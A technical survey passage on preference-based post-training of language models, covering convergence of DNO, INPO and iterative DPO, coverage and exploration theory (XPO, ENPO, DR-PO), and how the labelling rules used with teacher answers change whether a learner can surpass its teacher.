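$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_t) = -\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathcal{P}(\mu\succ\pi_t) + \log Z_t.$$

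Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and average one half under the learner, so $\log Z_t$ is at most $\frac{1}{2\beta}+\frac{1}{8\beta^2}$. Every round in which the teacher wins clearly therefore brings the learner closer to the teacher, and this cannot go on for ever. Adding up $T$ rounds gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{P}(\pi_t\succ\mu) \;\ge\; \frac12 - \frac{\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_1)}{T} - \frac{1}{8\beta}.$$

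The last term is a penalty for large steps. In the rock-paper-scissors example, where $\beta = 0.1$, it equals 1.25, so the bound guarantees nothing. With the best choice of $\beta$, the bound falls short of one half by $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_1)/2T}$. In the running example, this gap would take about 75 rounds to fall below five percentage points, although the learner actually passes its teacher in the first round. For a teacher at a KL distance of 456, it would take about 91,000 rounds.

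Swamy and colleagues introduced the same update in 2024 under the name SPO, and proved that an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds approaches a Nash policy. To use this mixture, a developer would have to store every round's model and pick one at random for each prompt. Rosset and colleagues call this unrealistic and instead select the best round on validation data. The bound supports that choice, since at least one round must do as well as the average, but only if the validation measures the win rate against the teacher, because the round that does best against another opponent may not beat the teacher.

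To get a guarantee for the last round, researchers tie the update to a fixed reference policy. They use the geometric mixture $\pi_t^{1-\tau/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\tau/\beta}$, normalised to sum to one.

| Method | Opponent that defines the reward | Policy that the update reweights | What approaches a Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO and exact DNO | Current learner | Current learner | Mixture of all rounds |
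| Nash-MD | Blend | Blend | Last round, in the KL-penalised game |
| INPO | Current learner | Blend | Mixture and last round, in the KL-penalised game |

Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues, requires samples from the blend. These are hard to obtain from a language model because the blend is defined over whole responses, so Munos and colleagues suggest approximating it by mixing the two models' probabilities word by word. INPO, the method of Zhang, Yu and colleagues, requires only responses from the current learner.

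INPO also avoids estimating win rates. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, let $h_t$ be the logarithm of the new policy's odds between them minus the logarithm of the blend's odds. The loss is the average of

$$\Big(h_t(\pi,y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The loss needs only one verdict per pair. Its target of $1/2\beta$ is too extreme for most individual pairs, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove that, over all pairs from the current learner, the loss differs only by a constant from one that uses exact win rates. Minimising it therefore gives the exact update.

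They bound the distance of the last round from the Nash policy by

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_T) \;\le\; \frac{32\,C^2}{\tau^2\,(T+1)}, \qquad C = \max(B\tau, 1),$$

where $B$ limits the logarithm of the ratio between the learner's probabilities and the reference policy's. The rate requires a price $\beta$ that grows from round to round, so that the steps shrink. It is a reassuring result in principle, but the numbers are large. Even in the best case of $C = 1$, with $\tau = 0.1$, the bound requires about 32,000 rounds to bring the distance below 0.1, whereas the longest run of Rosset and colleagues had six.

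The guarantee against the teacher loses $\tau$ times the teacher's distance from the reference policy, so a smaller $\tau$ tightens it, but the bound on the number of rounds grows with $1/\tau^2$. To keep the loss below five percentage points for a teacher at a distance of 456, $\tau$ would have to be about 0.0001, and the bound would exceed ten billion rounds. Actual training may converge much faster, but these theorems would not explain why.

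Chen, He and colleagues worked out when the last round settles and when it keeps cycling. They studied identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that maximises the win rate against whichever policy supplied the comparison responses. Let $\alpha$ be the weight of the current learner in the reference policy, with the rest on a fixed model, and let $\lambda$ be the share of comparison responses that come from the current learner. When both equal 1, the exact update is the same as DNO's. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle where each option beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+a$, the updates oscillate indefinitely around the Nash policy if

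$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

A fully moving reference has $\alpha = 1$, so it always oscillates when any of the comparison responses come from the learner. A larger $\beta$ weakens the oscillation but cannot remove it. Chen, He and colleagues also prove that the last round converges from any starting point when $\alpha$ and $\lambda/\beta$ are small enough. For a cycle with 80% win probabilities, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, any $\alpha$ below 0.48 is sufficient. With $\lambda = 1$, the limit is the Nash policy of the KL-penalised game with $\tau = \beta(1-\alpha)$, so the stable case has only the weaker guarantee against the teacher.

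To see whether such cycles arise outside textbook examples, they built preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. Each table had four responses, and a randomly chosen quality decided each comparison. The tables included 118 cyclic ones and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. In simulations on the cyclic tables, which did not involve training a language model, oscillation generally became stronger as $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ increased, though it varied a lot from table to table. Choosing a different quality for each pair makes cycles more likely, so these counts are weak evidence of how often a single judge's preferences are cyclic.

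*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the last round can converge without a KL penalty. It studies an "optimistic" update, which counts the latest rewards twice and subtracts those from the round before, in effect anticipating the opponent's next move. After an initial phase, the last round's distance from a Nash policy shrinks by a constant factor per round, provided that some Nash policy gives every response a positive probability. But a Nash policy of that kind draws with every teacher, so the learner in this result converges to matching its teacher, not surpassing it.

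### Where repeated rounds of exact DPO lead

Iterative DPO is more common in practice than any of these game-based methods. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with scores $r(x,y)$, one exact round with the current learner as reference gives $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,e^{r/\beta}$. Here the reward is the score itself, which stays the same from round to round, so the exponents simply add up:

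$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Ten rounds with a KL penalty weight of $\beta$ are equivalent to one round with a weight of $\beta/10$. As the number of rounds $T$ grows, the learner concentrates on the highest-scoring response among those the initial policy could give. If several responses share the highest score, their probabilities stay in the same proportions as in the initial policy.

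Chen, He and colleagues prove that exact DPO has the same solution for every source of pairs that includes all responses if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. When they do, and the reference policy stays fixed, fresh samples don't change the solution, so later rounds can help only by correcting errors from limited data or imperfect training.

He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, gave the first convergence analysis of iterative DPO with a moving reference. Given enough data, the gap between the learner's average score and the best possible one shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta/T$. If the best response leads every other by at least $\Delta$, the total variation distance between the learner and the policy that always gives that response falls exponentially in $T\Delta/\beta$. Both results assume realizability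 and bounded probability ratios, as the DNO theorem does. Both also include a statistical error that grows with the number of rounds if the amount of data per round is fixed, so adding rounds without increasing that amount can eventually do harm.

In the appendix to their paper on self-play, Li and colleagues claim instead that every round of iterative DPO brings the learner closer to the policy $\pi^{e}\propto e^{r}$, as measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{e}\,\|\,\pi_t)$. In the running example, this policy assigns a, b and c probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The exact updates with $\beta = 1$ contradict the claim.

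| Round | a | b | c | Win rate against the teacher | Distance from $\pi^{e}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 41.1% | 1.040 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 53.5% | 0.232 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 | 64.9% | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.859 | 70.5% | 0.164 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 72.6% | 0.492 |

The learner comes very close to $\pi^{e}$ in the second round, then moves past it, and the distance grows without limit. The error is in the last step of the proof, which assumes that $\pi^{e}$ has the highest possible average score. Its average is 1.58, while the learner's is 1.85 after three rounds. The inequality holds if the policy that always answers c replaces $\pi^{e}$. The KL divergence from that policy to the learner falls in every round, from 2.30 at the start to 0.06 after four rounds, in agreement with He and colleagues.

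The corrected limit is better for a learner that is trying to surpass its teacher. Its win rate in this example is 73.8%, the highest that any policy can reach, whereas a limit at $\pi^{e}$ would have capped the learner at about 64.6%. However, the learner loses variety and ends up giving one response to every prompt. Chen, He and colleagues prove a similar collapse for identity preference optimisation with a moving reference, under a strict form of strong transitivity.

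Keeping part of the reference policy fixed stops the collapse before it is complete. If the current learner has weight $\alpha$ in the reference, repeated exact DPO converges to the solution of the KL-penalised objective with coefficient $\beta(1-\alpha)$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the learner in the running example converges to the table's second-round policy, and its win rate against its teacher stays at 64.9% however many more rounds follow.

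## Finding responses better than the teacher's: coverage and exploration

The exact updates of the previous section reweight every possible response, but real training uses only responses sampled from some policy. If no training pair in the running example contains c, the DPO loss depends only on the odds between a and b, so it gives the learner no evidence that the judge prefers c to both. A learner can learn to prefer a better response only if the data contain that response, or others from which the model can infer its quality. Coverage theory analyses how much data this requires and which policies should generate the responses.

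### Two measures of coverage

The simplest measure compares probabilities. If $\pi^*$ is the policy that training is meant to reach and $\pi$ supplies the responses, the density ratio is

$$C_{\mathrm{ratio}} = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, interpret the coverage coefficient as roughly the number of responses one must draw to get a good one by chance. The coefficient $\mathfrak{C}_t$ in DNO's theorem is of the same kind.

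If a policy gives a good response with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ draws all miss it is $(1-p)^N$. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 29 draws at $p = 0.1$, 2,995 at $p = 0.001$ and about 3 million at $p = 10^{-6}$. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) averages the expected number of draws, $1/p$, over prompts. The hardest prompts dominate this average. If the best response has probability 0.1 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the rest, the average is 505 draws, although the policy gives the best response about 5% of the time overall.

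Density ratios treat every response as unrelated to every other, whereas a language model generalises between similar ones. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, therefore describe each response by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ and measure how widely a policy's responses vary in them:

$$\mathbb{V}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(\phi(x,y)-\bar\phi_\pi(x)\big)\big(\phi(x,y)-\bar\phi_\pi(x)\big)^{\!\top}\Big],$$

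where $\bar\phi_\pi(x)$ is the policy's average feature list for the prompt. The coverage of $\pi^*$ by $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which $\mathbb{V}(\pi^*) \preceq C\,\mathbb{V}(\pi)$. In other words, the target's responses have at most $C$ times the variance of the training responses in any direction. This number never exceeds the density ratio and can be far smaller.

Suppose a response may cite a source, show its working, do both or do neither. The learner does both once in a million responses and gives each of the other three responses about a third of the time. The target policy does both half the time and splits the rest evenly between the two single-feature responses. The density ratio is then 500,000, but the feature coverage is only 1.125, because the learner's three common responses vary in both features. The judge's verdicts on those responses show what each feature is worth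 and, if the two values add up, that the combination is best. If the features interfered with each other when combined, those verdicts would not show it.

### Rounds that improve their own data

With Bradley-Terry preferences and a fixed reference policy, fresh samples do not change the solution of exact DPO, but they can make training much faster. Kim and colleagues explain the speedup with what they call the coverage improvement principle: each round produces a policy that covers the target better than the last one, so the next batch of pairs is more informative.

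Their policies are linear softmax policies, which means that training keeps the features fixed and adjusts only a list of weights $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)},\qquad \|\theta\|\le R.$$

The starting policy $\pi_0$ is also the reference policy. The target $\pi^*$ is the KL-penalised optimum, with weights $\theta^*$. Kim and colleagues assume that the model class contains this target, that its responses vary in every feature direction, and that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of the target by any policy whose weights lie within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. Then $C(0)=1$ and $C(r)\le e^{2r}$.

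In each round the current learner writes $n$ pairs, the judge labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch. If the weights were within $r_k$ of the target before the round, then with high probability they are afterwards within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

and $A$ collects the factors that do not depend on coverage. For an illustration, take $R = 3$, $C(r) = e^{2r}$, $A = R^2 = 9$ and $n = 1{,}000$.

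| Round | Coverage of the target by the policy that writes the pairs | Distance from the target afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3.000 |
| 1 | 403 | 1.905 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.638 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.106 |

The five rounds use 5,000 pairs. If the starting policy generated all the pairs, the coverage would stay at 403, and the same formula would require about 321,000 pairs for the same accuracy. The formula guarantees progress here only if the first batch has more than 403 pairs, the coverage of the starting policy. With 400 pairs per round, it gives a distance of 3.01 after the first round.

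The theorem of Kim and colleagues has the same shape. Once the batch size exceeds a threshold proportional to $C(R)$, $K$ rounds give

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi_K\,\|\,\pi^*) \;\le\; \|\hat\theta_K-\theta^*\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{n},\; R^2\eta^{2K}\Big\},$$

where $\eta<1$ is a shrinkage factor that the developer can choose, at the price of larger batches, and $\lesssim$ leaves out factors for $\eta$, the number of features and logarithms. The second term falls exponentially in the number of rounds until the first, the noise of a single batch, takes over.

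For comparison, they prove that any method that learns from $n$ pairs written by the starting policy has a worst-case error of at least order $\sqrt{C(R)/n}$, so an accuracy of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $C(R)/\epsilon^2$ pairs. On-policy rounds need about $R^2/\epsilon^2$ or $C(R)\log(R/\epsilon)$ pairs, whichever is larger. Both approaches need more pairs when the starting policy's coverage is poor, but offline training multiplies $C(R)$ by $1/\epsilon^2$ and on-policy training multiplies it only by a logarithm.

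The analysis also suggests giving the judge large batches early on, because coverage is poor then, and a large last batch for precision. The batches in between can be small. If $C(r)$ grows fast enough with distance, the number of rounds needed does not depend on the target accuracy.

The theorem's constants are too large for planning an actual run. When scores are of order one, the threshold includes a factor of about 2,800 and another that grows with the square of the number of features, so the theorem is useful mainly for showing how the threshold scales.

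### When the target itself loses to the teacher

The theorem concerns the distance to the KL-penalised optimum and does not involve a teacher. The learner can surpass its teacher only if this optimum does. In the running example, with $\beta = 2$ and the original learner as reference, the optimum gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.439, 0.362 and 0.199, and wins only 46.8% of comparisons with the teacher. Further rounds would then bring the learner closer to a policy that loses to the teacher more often than it wins. The optimum beats this teacher only if $\beta$ is below about 1.34.

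With $\beta = 1$, the target beats the teacher 53.5% of the time, a margin of 3.5 percentage points over an even split. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between learner and target is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, and so is the difference in their win rates. A learner whose weights are within 0.05 of the target's therefore surpasses the teacher too. At this accuracy, the offline bound multiplies the coverage by 400, and the on-policy bound with $R=3$ multiplies it by about 4.

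### A designed sample, and the experiments

Kim and colleagues also describe a two-round sampling scheme that does not depend on the starting policy's coverage. In both rounds, half the data come from the current learner and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses. They construct the fixed distribution with G-optimal design, a statistical method for choosing observations to minimise the largest uncertainty in any prediction. The first round produces a policy that is tolerably accurate everywhere and so covers the target. In the second round, samples from this policy make the learner more accurate. About $dR^2/\epsilon^2$ pairs per round are enough, where $d$ is the number of features. However, building the design requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses for every prompt, which is infeasible for ordinary text.

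Their experiments tested the simpler on-policy rounds. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, an open model built for research, learned to summarise Reddit posts over five rounds, with a larger reward model as judge. The learner improved throughout, while a copy trained for five passes over the first round's data stalled after one pass and then got worse. But the on-policy learner received five times as many judgements, so the comparison doesn't show that it learned more from each judgement.

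On general chat, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model started with a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval. Three rounds of on-policy training raised this to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, while three passes over offline data raised it to 41.3%. The shrinking gains are consistent with exponential convergence, though three rounds are too few to distinguish it from other patterns.

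Coverage may not explain the whole gap between offline and iterative training. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained both kinds of learner from the same initial preference data, and the iterative learner still performed better. Their iterative method first fits a separate preference model to those data, and this model was more accurate on newly generated responses than the probabilities of a DPO policy. An offline method that learned from the preference model's estimated probabilities performed about as well as iterative DPO and cut training time by 42%. Better labels cannot explain Kim and colleagues' summarisation result, because the same reward model labelled the data for both learners. Better coverage and better labels probably both contribute to the gap.

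### Passive sampling and deliberate exploration

On-policy training explores only through the randomness of the learner's own answers. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) constructed a problem where this fails, with two responses and a reference policy that almost never gives the better one. With constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable value of the KL-penalised objective, for any number of rounds up to $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$. That limit is 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$ but about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$, and developers use values in this range.

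Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

where the reference policy wrote the responses $\tilde y_i$. Minimising this term moves probability away from familiar responses and towards others, so that in effect the learner assumes the best about what it has not yet tried. The judge either confirms the assumption, in which case the learner has found a better response, or corrects it. In each new pair, the current learner writes one response and the reference policy the other. The guarantee also holds if another fixed policy writes the second response, so a teacher could do it.

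Xie and colleagues prove that XPO comes within $\epsilon$ of the KL-penalised optimum after on the order of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$ samples, times a factor that grows exponentially with the score range $r_{\max}$. The coverability $C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)$ measures how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover every policy in the class, and does not depend on the reference policy. In the two-response problem it is at most 2. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, realizability and bounded probability ratios. It also assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss, which is harder with the extra term because the problem is no longer convex.

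The exponential factor in $r_{\max}$ comes from comparisons in which one response almost always wins. If responses scoring 8 and 9 are each compared with one scoring 0, they win 99.966% and 99.988% of the time, and it would take roughly 10,000 judgements of each before the difference exceeded its standard error. Compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time. To avoid this problem, *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SE-POPO, which periodically replaces the comparison policy with the latest learner and rewards exploration according to the win rate it might achieve instead of the score. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with $r_{\max}$. By the same reasoning, comparisons with a teacher's answers are informative only while the learner is near the teacher's level.

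Xiong and colleagues' 2024 iterative method computes a separate exploration policy. According to Kim and colleagues, it needs about $d$ rounds, each with a new exploration policy and a batch of order $d/\epsilon^2$. Chen, Chen and colleagues object that the optimisation needed to find such policies is intractable, so the published experiments use heuristics instead.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, extend the question to judges with cyclic preferences, where exploration must also find opponents that expose the learner's weaknesses. They show that INPO can fail just as online DPO does. In their worst case, its policies stay a constant distance from the Nash policy until the number of samples reaches the order of $e^{1/(4\tau)}$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the fixed reference policy.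 Their method, ENPO, adds a term that keeps each new policy close to the last. It also adds an explorer, a policy chosen to produce the responses on which the latest learner and some alternative policy could still disagree most, given the pairs collected so far.

ENPO's total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only as $\sqrt T$, with no exponential dependence on $1/\tau$. This guarantee assumes a finite model class that contains the exact updates. Round $t$ uses on the order of $t^3$ judgements, so reaching an average shortfall of $\epsilon$ would take about $1/\epsilon^8$ judgements in total. A variant, BENPO, reduces the total shortfall to order $\log T$, but requires a procedure that solves the whole game in every round.

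| Method | Source of new responses | Guarantee | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Learner's own randomness | Can need $e^{1/(8\beta)}$ samples | Bradley-Terry |
| Xiong and colleagues | Separate exploration policy | Batches of order $d/\epsilon^2$, about $d$ rounds | Bradley-Terry |
| XPO | Bonus for unfamiliar responses | Order $C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)/\epsilon^2$, exponential in $r_{\max}$ | Bradley-Terry |
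| SE-POPO | Bonus for possible win rate, updated opponent | Polynomial in $r_{\max}$ | Bradley-Terry |
| INPO | Learner's own randomness | Can need $e^{1/(4\tau)}$ samples | General |
| ENPO | Explorer that seeks disagreement | Shortfall of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds | General |

Nan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds with INPO and with a simplified ENPO. INPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 53.7% on AlpacaEval at its best setting. The simplified ENPO reached 58.3% at its own best setting, which used steps eight times larger. With steps that large, INPO fell to 30.2%, below the model's 34.8% before training. At the default step size, the simplified ENPO scored 52.0% and had no advantage over INPO. Much of its gain may therefore come from the term that stabilises large steps, and the comparison doesn't separate that term's effect from the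 effect of exploration.

With $\tau = 0.0025$, the default in the INPO experiments, the lower bounds give a worst case on the order of $e^{100}$ samples. INPO gained 19 points in three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, so this base model (the pretrained model from which training starts) covered good chat answers far better than in the worst case.

### How far the base model limits the learner

Deliberate exploration reduces the number of judgements, but the learner still has to produce the responses. Foster and colleagues count the two costs separately for linear softmax policies. XPO already showed that the number of judgements need not depend on the base model's coverage. The number of responses drawn from the model does depend on it. With scores in a range of 1 and enough features, any algorithm must draw at least on the order of

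$$\min\big\{C_{\mathrm{ratio}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)}\big\}$$

responses, unless it asks the judge about at least an eighth of all possible responses. In the proof, a single hidden response earns a high reward. An algorithm can either search through exponentially many settings of the weights, or keep drawing from the base model until the hidden response appears.

Their algorithm SpannerSampling comes close to this limit. It draws many pairs from the base model but consults the judge only about those whose features differ enough from the pairs already judged. The number of such pairs depends on the number of features, not on coverage, so extra sampling requires more computation but no more judgements. However, the resulting policy still has to draw about $C_{\mathrm{ratio}}$ responses from the base model every time it answers a prompt.

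Generalisation therefore helps the learner recognise a good response, but does not always help it find one. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) reaches a similar result for tasks with one correct answer of $N$ words and a reward only when every word is right, even though its linear model generalises between prompts. The number of rewards needed to make the learner reliable on a prompt grows as $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the policy writing the answers is correct on that prompt. On prompts where the base model is hardly better than chance, this number can be exponential in $N$. In the paper's simulation, the average probability of a correct answer on such prompts stayed at zero.

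Checking each word stops the number of tries needed from growing exponentially with the length of the answer. A random guess at an answer made up of 20 two-way choices has about one chance in a million of being right, but a learner told after each choice whether it was correct needs only about 40 tries on average. The partial credit used by Fu and colleagues relies on the same effect.

Good coverage at the start can also disappear during training. Huang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE, the basic form of policy gradient. For example, if a learner gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01, one exact gradient step of size 1 on its softmax weights raises its average score from 0.71 to 0.79 but lowers the probability of c from 1% to 0.92%. Because b is common and better than average, it gains the probability that a loses, while c is too rare for the step to increase its weight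 much. The exact KL-penalised update with $\beta=1$ would instead raise the probability of c to 3.3%.

In their worst case, the base model needs at most six draws on average to find the best response, but REINFORCE makes that response exponentially rare before its probability recovers. A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow the final policy is also too weak to stop the collapse. They show that strong penalties avoid the problem if training regularly resets the reference policy to the current learner.

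Kim and colleagues recommend the opposite, a fixed reference, because repeated resets concentrate the policy on one response. In their experiment, a method with resets peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. The recommendations differ because Kim and colleagues want to reproduce a particular distribution of responses, while Huang and colleagues want the highest reward. The highest reward is the relevant goal for surpassing a teacher under a Bradley-Terry judge.

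### What a teacher's samples add

The lower bound of Foster and colleagues assumes that the learner draws responses only from its own family of models, which no longer holds when a teacher supplies responses too. If the base model gives a good response once in a million answers and the teacher gives it once in a hundred, a 95% chance of seeing it takes 299 answers from the teacher or 3 million from the base model. Even the teacher in the running example, which gives c only one time in ten, has a 57% chance of giving it at least once in eight answers.

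Kim and colleagues note that when another language model writes the data, its coverage replaces that of the starting policy in the offline bound. An equal mixture of learner and teacher responses is safer, because by either measure its coverage coefficient is at most twice the smaller of the two policies' coefficients. It can also be far smaller than both. Suppose the target gives two good responses equally often, the learner gives them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.0001, and the teacher has those probabilities swapped. Each policy alone has a density ratio of 5,000, but the mixture has a ratio of about 10.

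Seeing the response does not ensure that the learner can produce it, as in the example of the short road between two cliffs.

*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses stored texts to start a learner from openings it would rarely write itself. The method, DR-PO, truncates a text from a dataset at a random point and lets the current learner finish it. A reward model scores the result, and the learner is then updated by reinforcement learning. DR-PO resembles PPO++, except that it takes its openings from the dataset instead of having a guide write some of them.

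In the theorem, the starting policy wrote both the stored texts and the pairs used to fit the reward model. For any comparison policy $\pi^{c}$ that these data cover,

$$J(\pi^{c}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big(\sqrt{C_1}+\sqrt{C_2}\big)\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{reward}} + 2H\sqrt{C_3}\;\epsilon_{\mathrm{value}} + \epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

The three errors come from the reward model, the value estimates and incomplete optimisation. $C_1$ is the density ratio between $\pi^{c}$ and the starting policy for whole responses, and $C_3$ is the same ratio for single steps. $C_2$ limits the ratio for policies that stay close to the starting policy, including the learner. The learner is therefore at least as good as every covered policy, up to these errors. If the starting policy is a perfect copy of the teacher in the running example, the data cover the policy that always answers c, with a ratio of 10. If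 the errors are small enough, the learner's average score approaches 2, compared with the teacher's 0.9. The learner is not guaranteed to match a policy that the data do not cover, however good that policy is.

In the experiments, the openings came from human-written summaries. GPT-4 preferred the DR-PO learner's summaries to these in 70.2% of comparisons, so by GPT-4's judgement the learner surpassed the writers whose openings it had practised on. PPO without the openings won 62.3%, and the supervised model both started from won 31.6%, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. When Chang, Zhan and colleagues varied the share of attempts that began from a stored opening, the win rate was 60.7% with none, 66.5% with half and 68.5% with all. These last three figures each come from one training run tested on 600 prompts, with a standard error of about two points, but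 the trend agrees with the main result.

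## Letting the teacher's answers compete with the learner's

A teacher can give good answers that the learner rarely produces, but some of the teacher's answers will be worse than the learner's own. The practical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), by Rosset and colleagues, therefore ranks one teacher answer per prompt alongside several of the learner's. The learner trains on whichever answers the judge scores higher.

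### One round of practical DNO

The main experiment used UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 prompts, split into three parts so that each round had new prompts. The teacher, GPT-4-Turbo, answered every prompt once. A round then has five steps:

1. The current learner writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The judge, also GPT-4-Turbo, reads these and the teacher's answer side by side and scores all six out of 6 for qualities such as correctness and concision.
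3. A program forms training pairs. The preferred answer must score at least 5. The rejected answer must score at least two points lower if the teacher wrote the preferred one, or one point lower if the learner did.
4. The program adds some earlier pairs, up to 30% of those from the previous round and 15% of those from the round before that.
5. The learner trains on all these pairs once with the DPO loss. The reference policy is the learner as it was at the start of the round.

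The minimum score of 5 stops the learner from training towards an answer that is only the best of a bad set. The margin is narrower for the learner's answers because the teacher's answers rarely scored below 5, which left little room to beat them by two points. The earlier pairs are there to stop the learner from returning to faults it has already unlearned.

Rosset and colleagues tested the wide margin separately with offline DPO. Training on the 42,000 pairs with a clear gap in score gave a win rate of 11.6%, compared with 9.6% for all 63,000 pairs. DNO's theorems cover exact updates, so they do not guarantee that the practical version improves in every round.

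Suppose the learner's five answers to a prompt score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the teacher's answer scores 5. The procedure forms ten pairs. The teacher's answer is preferred in two and rejected in one, and the other seven compare the learner's own answers with each other.

### Three rules for labelling the pairs

The same six answers give different training data under other rules. SPIN's rule, which always prefers the teacher's answer, would form five pairs. In one, the rejected answer would be the learner's best, which the judge scored above the teacher's. In another, it would be an answer that tied with the teacher's. A stricter rule, DNO-Restrictive, uses the judge's scores but keeps only pairs that the teacher's answer wins, which leaves two pairs here. The full DNO rule can prefer either the teacher's answer or the learner's.

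The running example shows where each rule leads if training is exact. For simplicity, let every pair consist of one teacher answer and one learner answer, with no minimum margin. Under the restrictive rule, response $y$ appears as preferred to $y'$ when the teacher gave $y$, the learner gave $y'$ and the judge sided with the teacher. The odds of finding the pair in this order and not the reverse are

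$$\frac{\mu(y)\,\pi_t(y')\,\mathcal{P}(y\succ y')}{\mu(y')\,\pi_t(y)\,\mathcal{P}(y'\succ y)},$$

where $\mu$ is the teacher and $\pi_t$ the current learner. With a Bradley-Terry judge, the ratio of the two preferences is $e^{r(y)-r(y')}$. Solving the DPO loss as before gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\left(\frac{\mu(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This is SPIN's update with an extra factor of $e^{r(y)}$. The learner stops changing when its policy is proportional to $\mu(y)e^{r(y)}$, which is the teacher's policy reweighted towards its better answers. The judge filters out many of the teacher's weaker answers, so the learner can surpass the teacher even though the teacher's answer wins every training pair.

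If either the teacher's or the learner's response may win, the probabilities $\mu$ and $\pi_t$ cancel from the odds. The update is then $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,e^{r/\beta}$, as in iterative DPO. The learner moves towards always giving the best response. With $\beta=1$, the three rules give the following win rates against the teacher.

| Round | Teacher always preferred | Only pairs the teacher wins | Either side may win |
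|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 41.1% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 53.5% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 64.9% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 70.5% |
| Limit | 50.0% | 56.3% | 73.8% |

The restrictive rule produces the better learner after one round, because it moves the learner towards the teacher and the judge's preferences at once. After that, the learner gains nothing more from it, but keeps improving under the full rule.

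### The 2024 experiment

Rosset and colleagues tested all three rules on Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Its win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval began at 7.0%. After three rounds, it was 16.1% when the teacher's answer was always preferred, 19.2% when only pairs the teacher won were used, and 25.0% when either answer could win.

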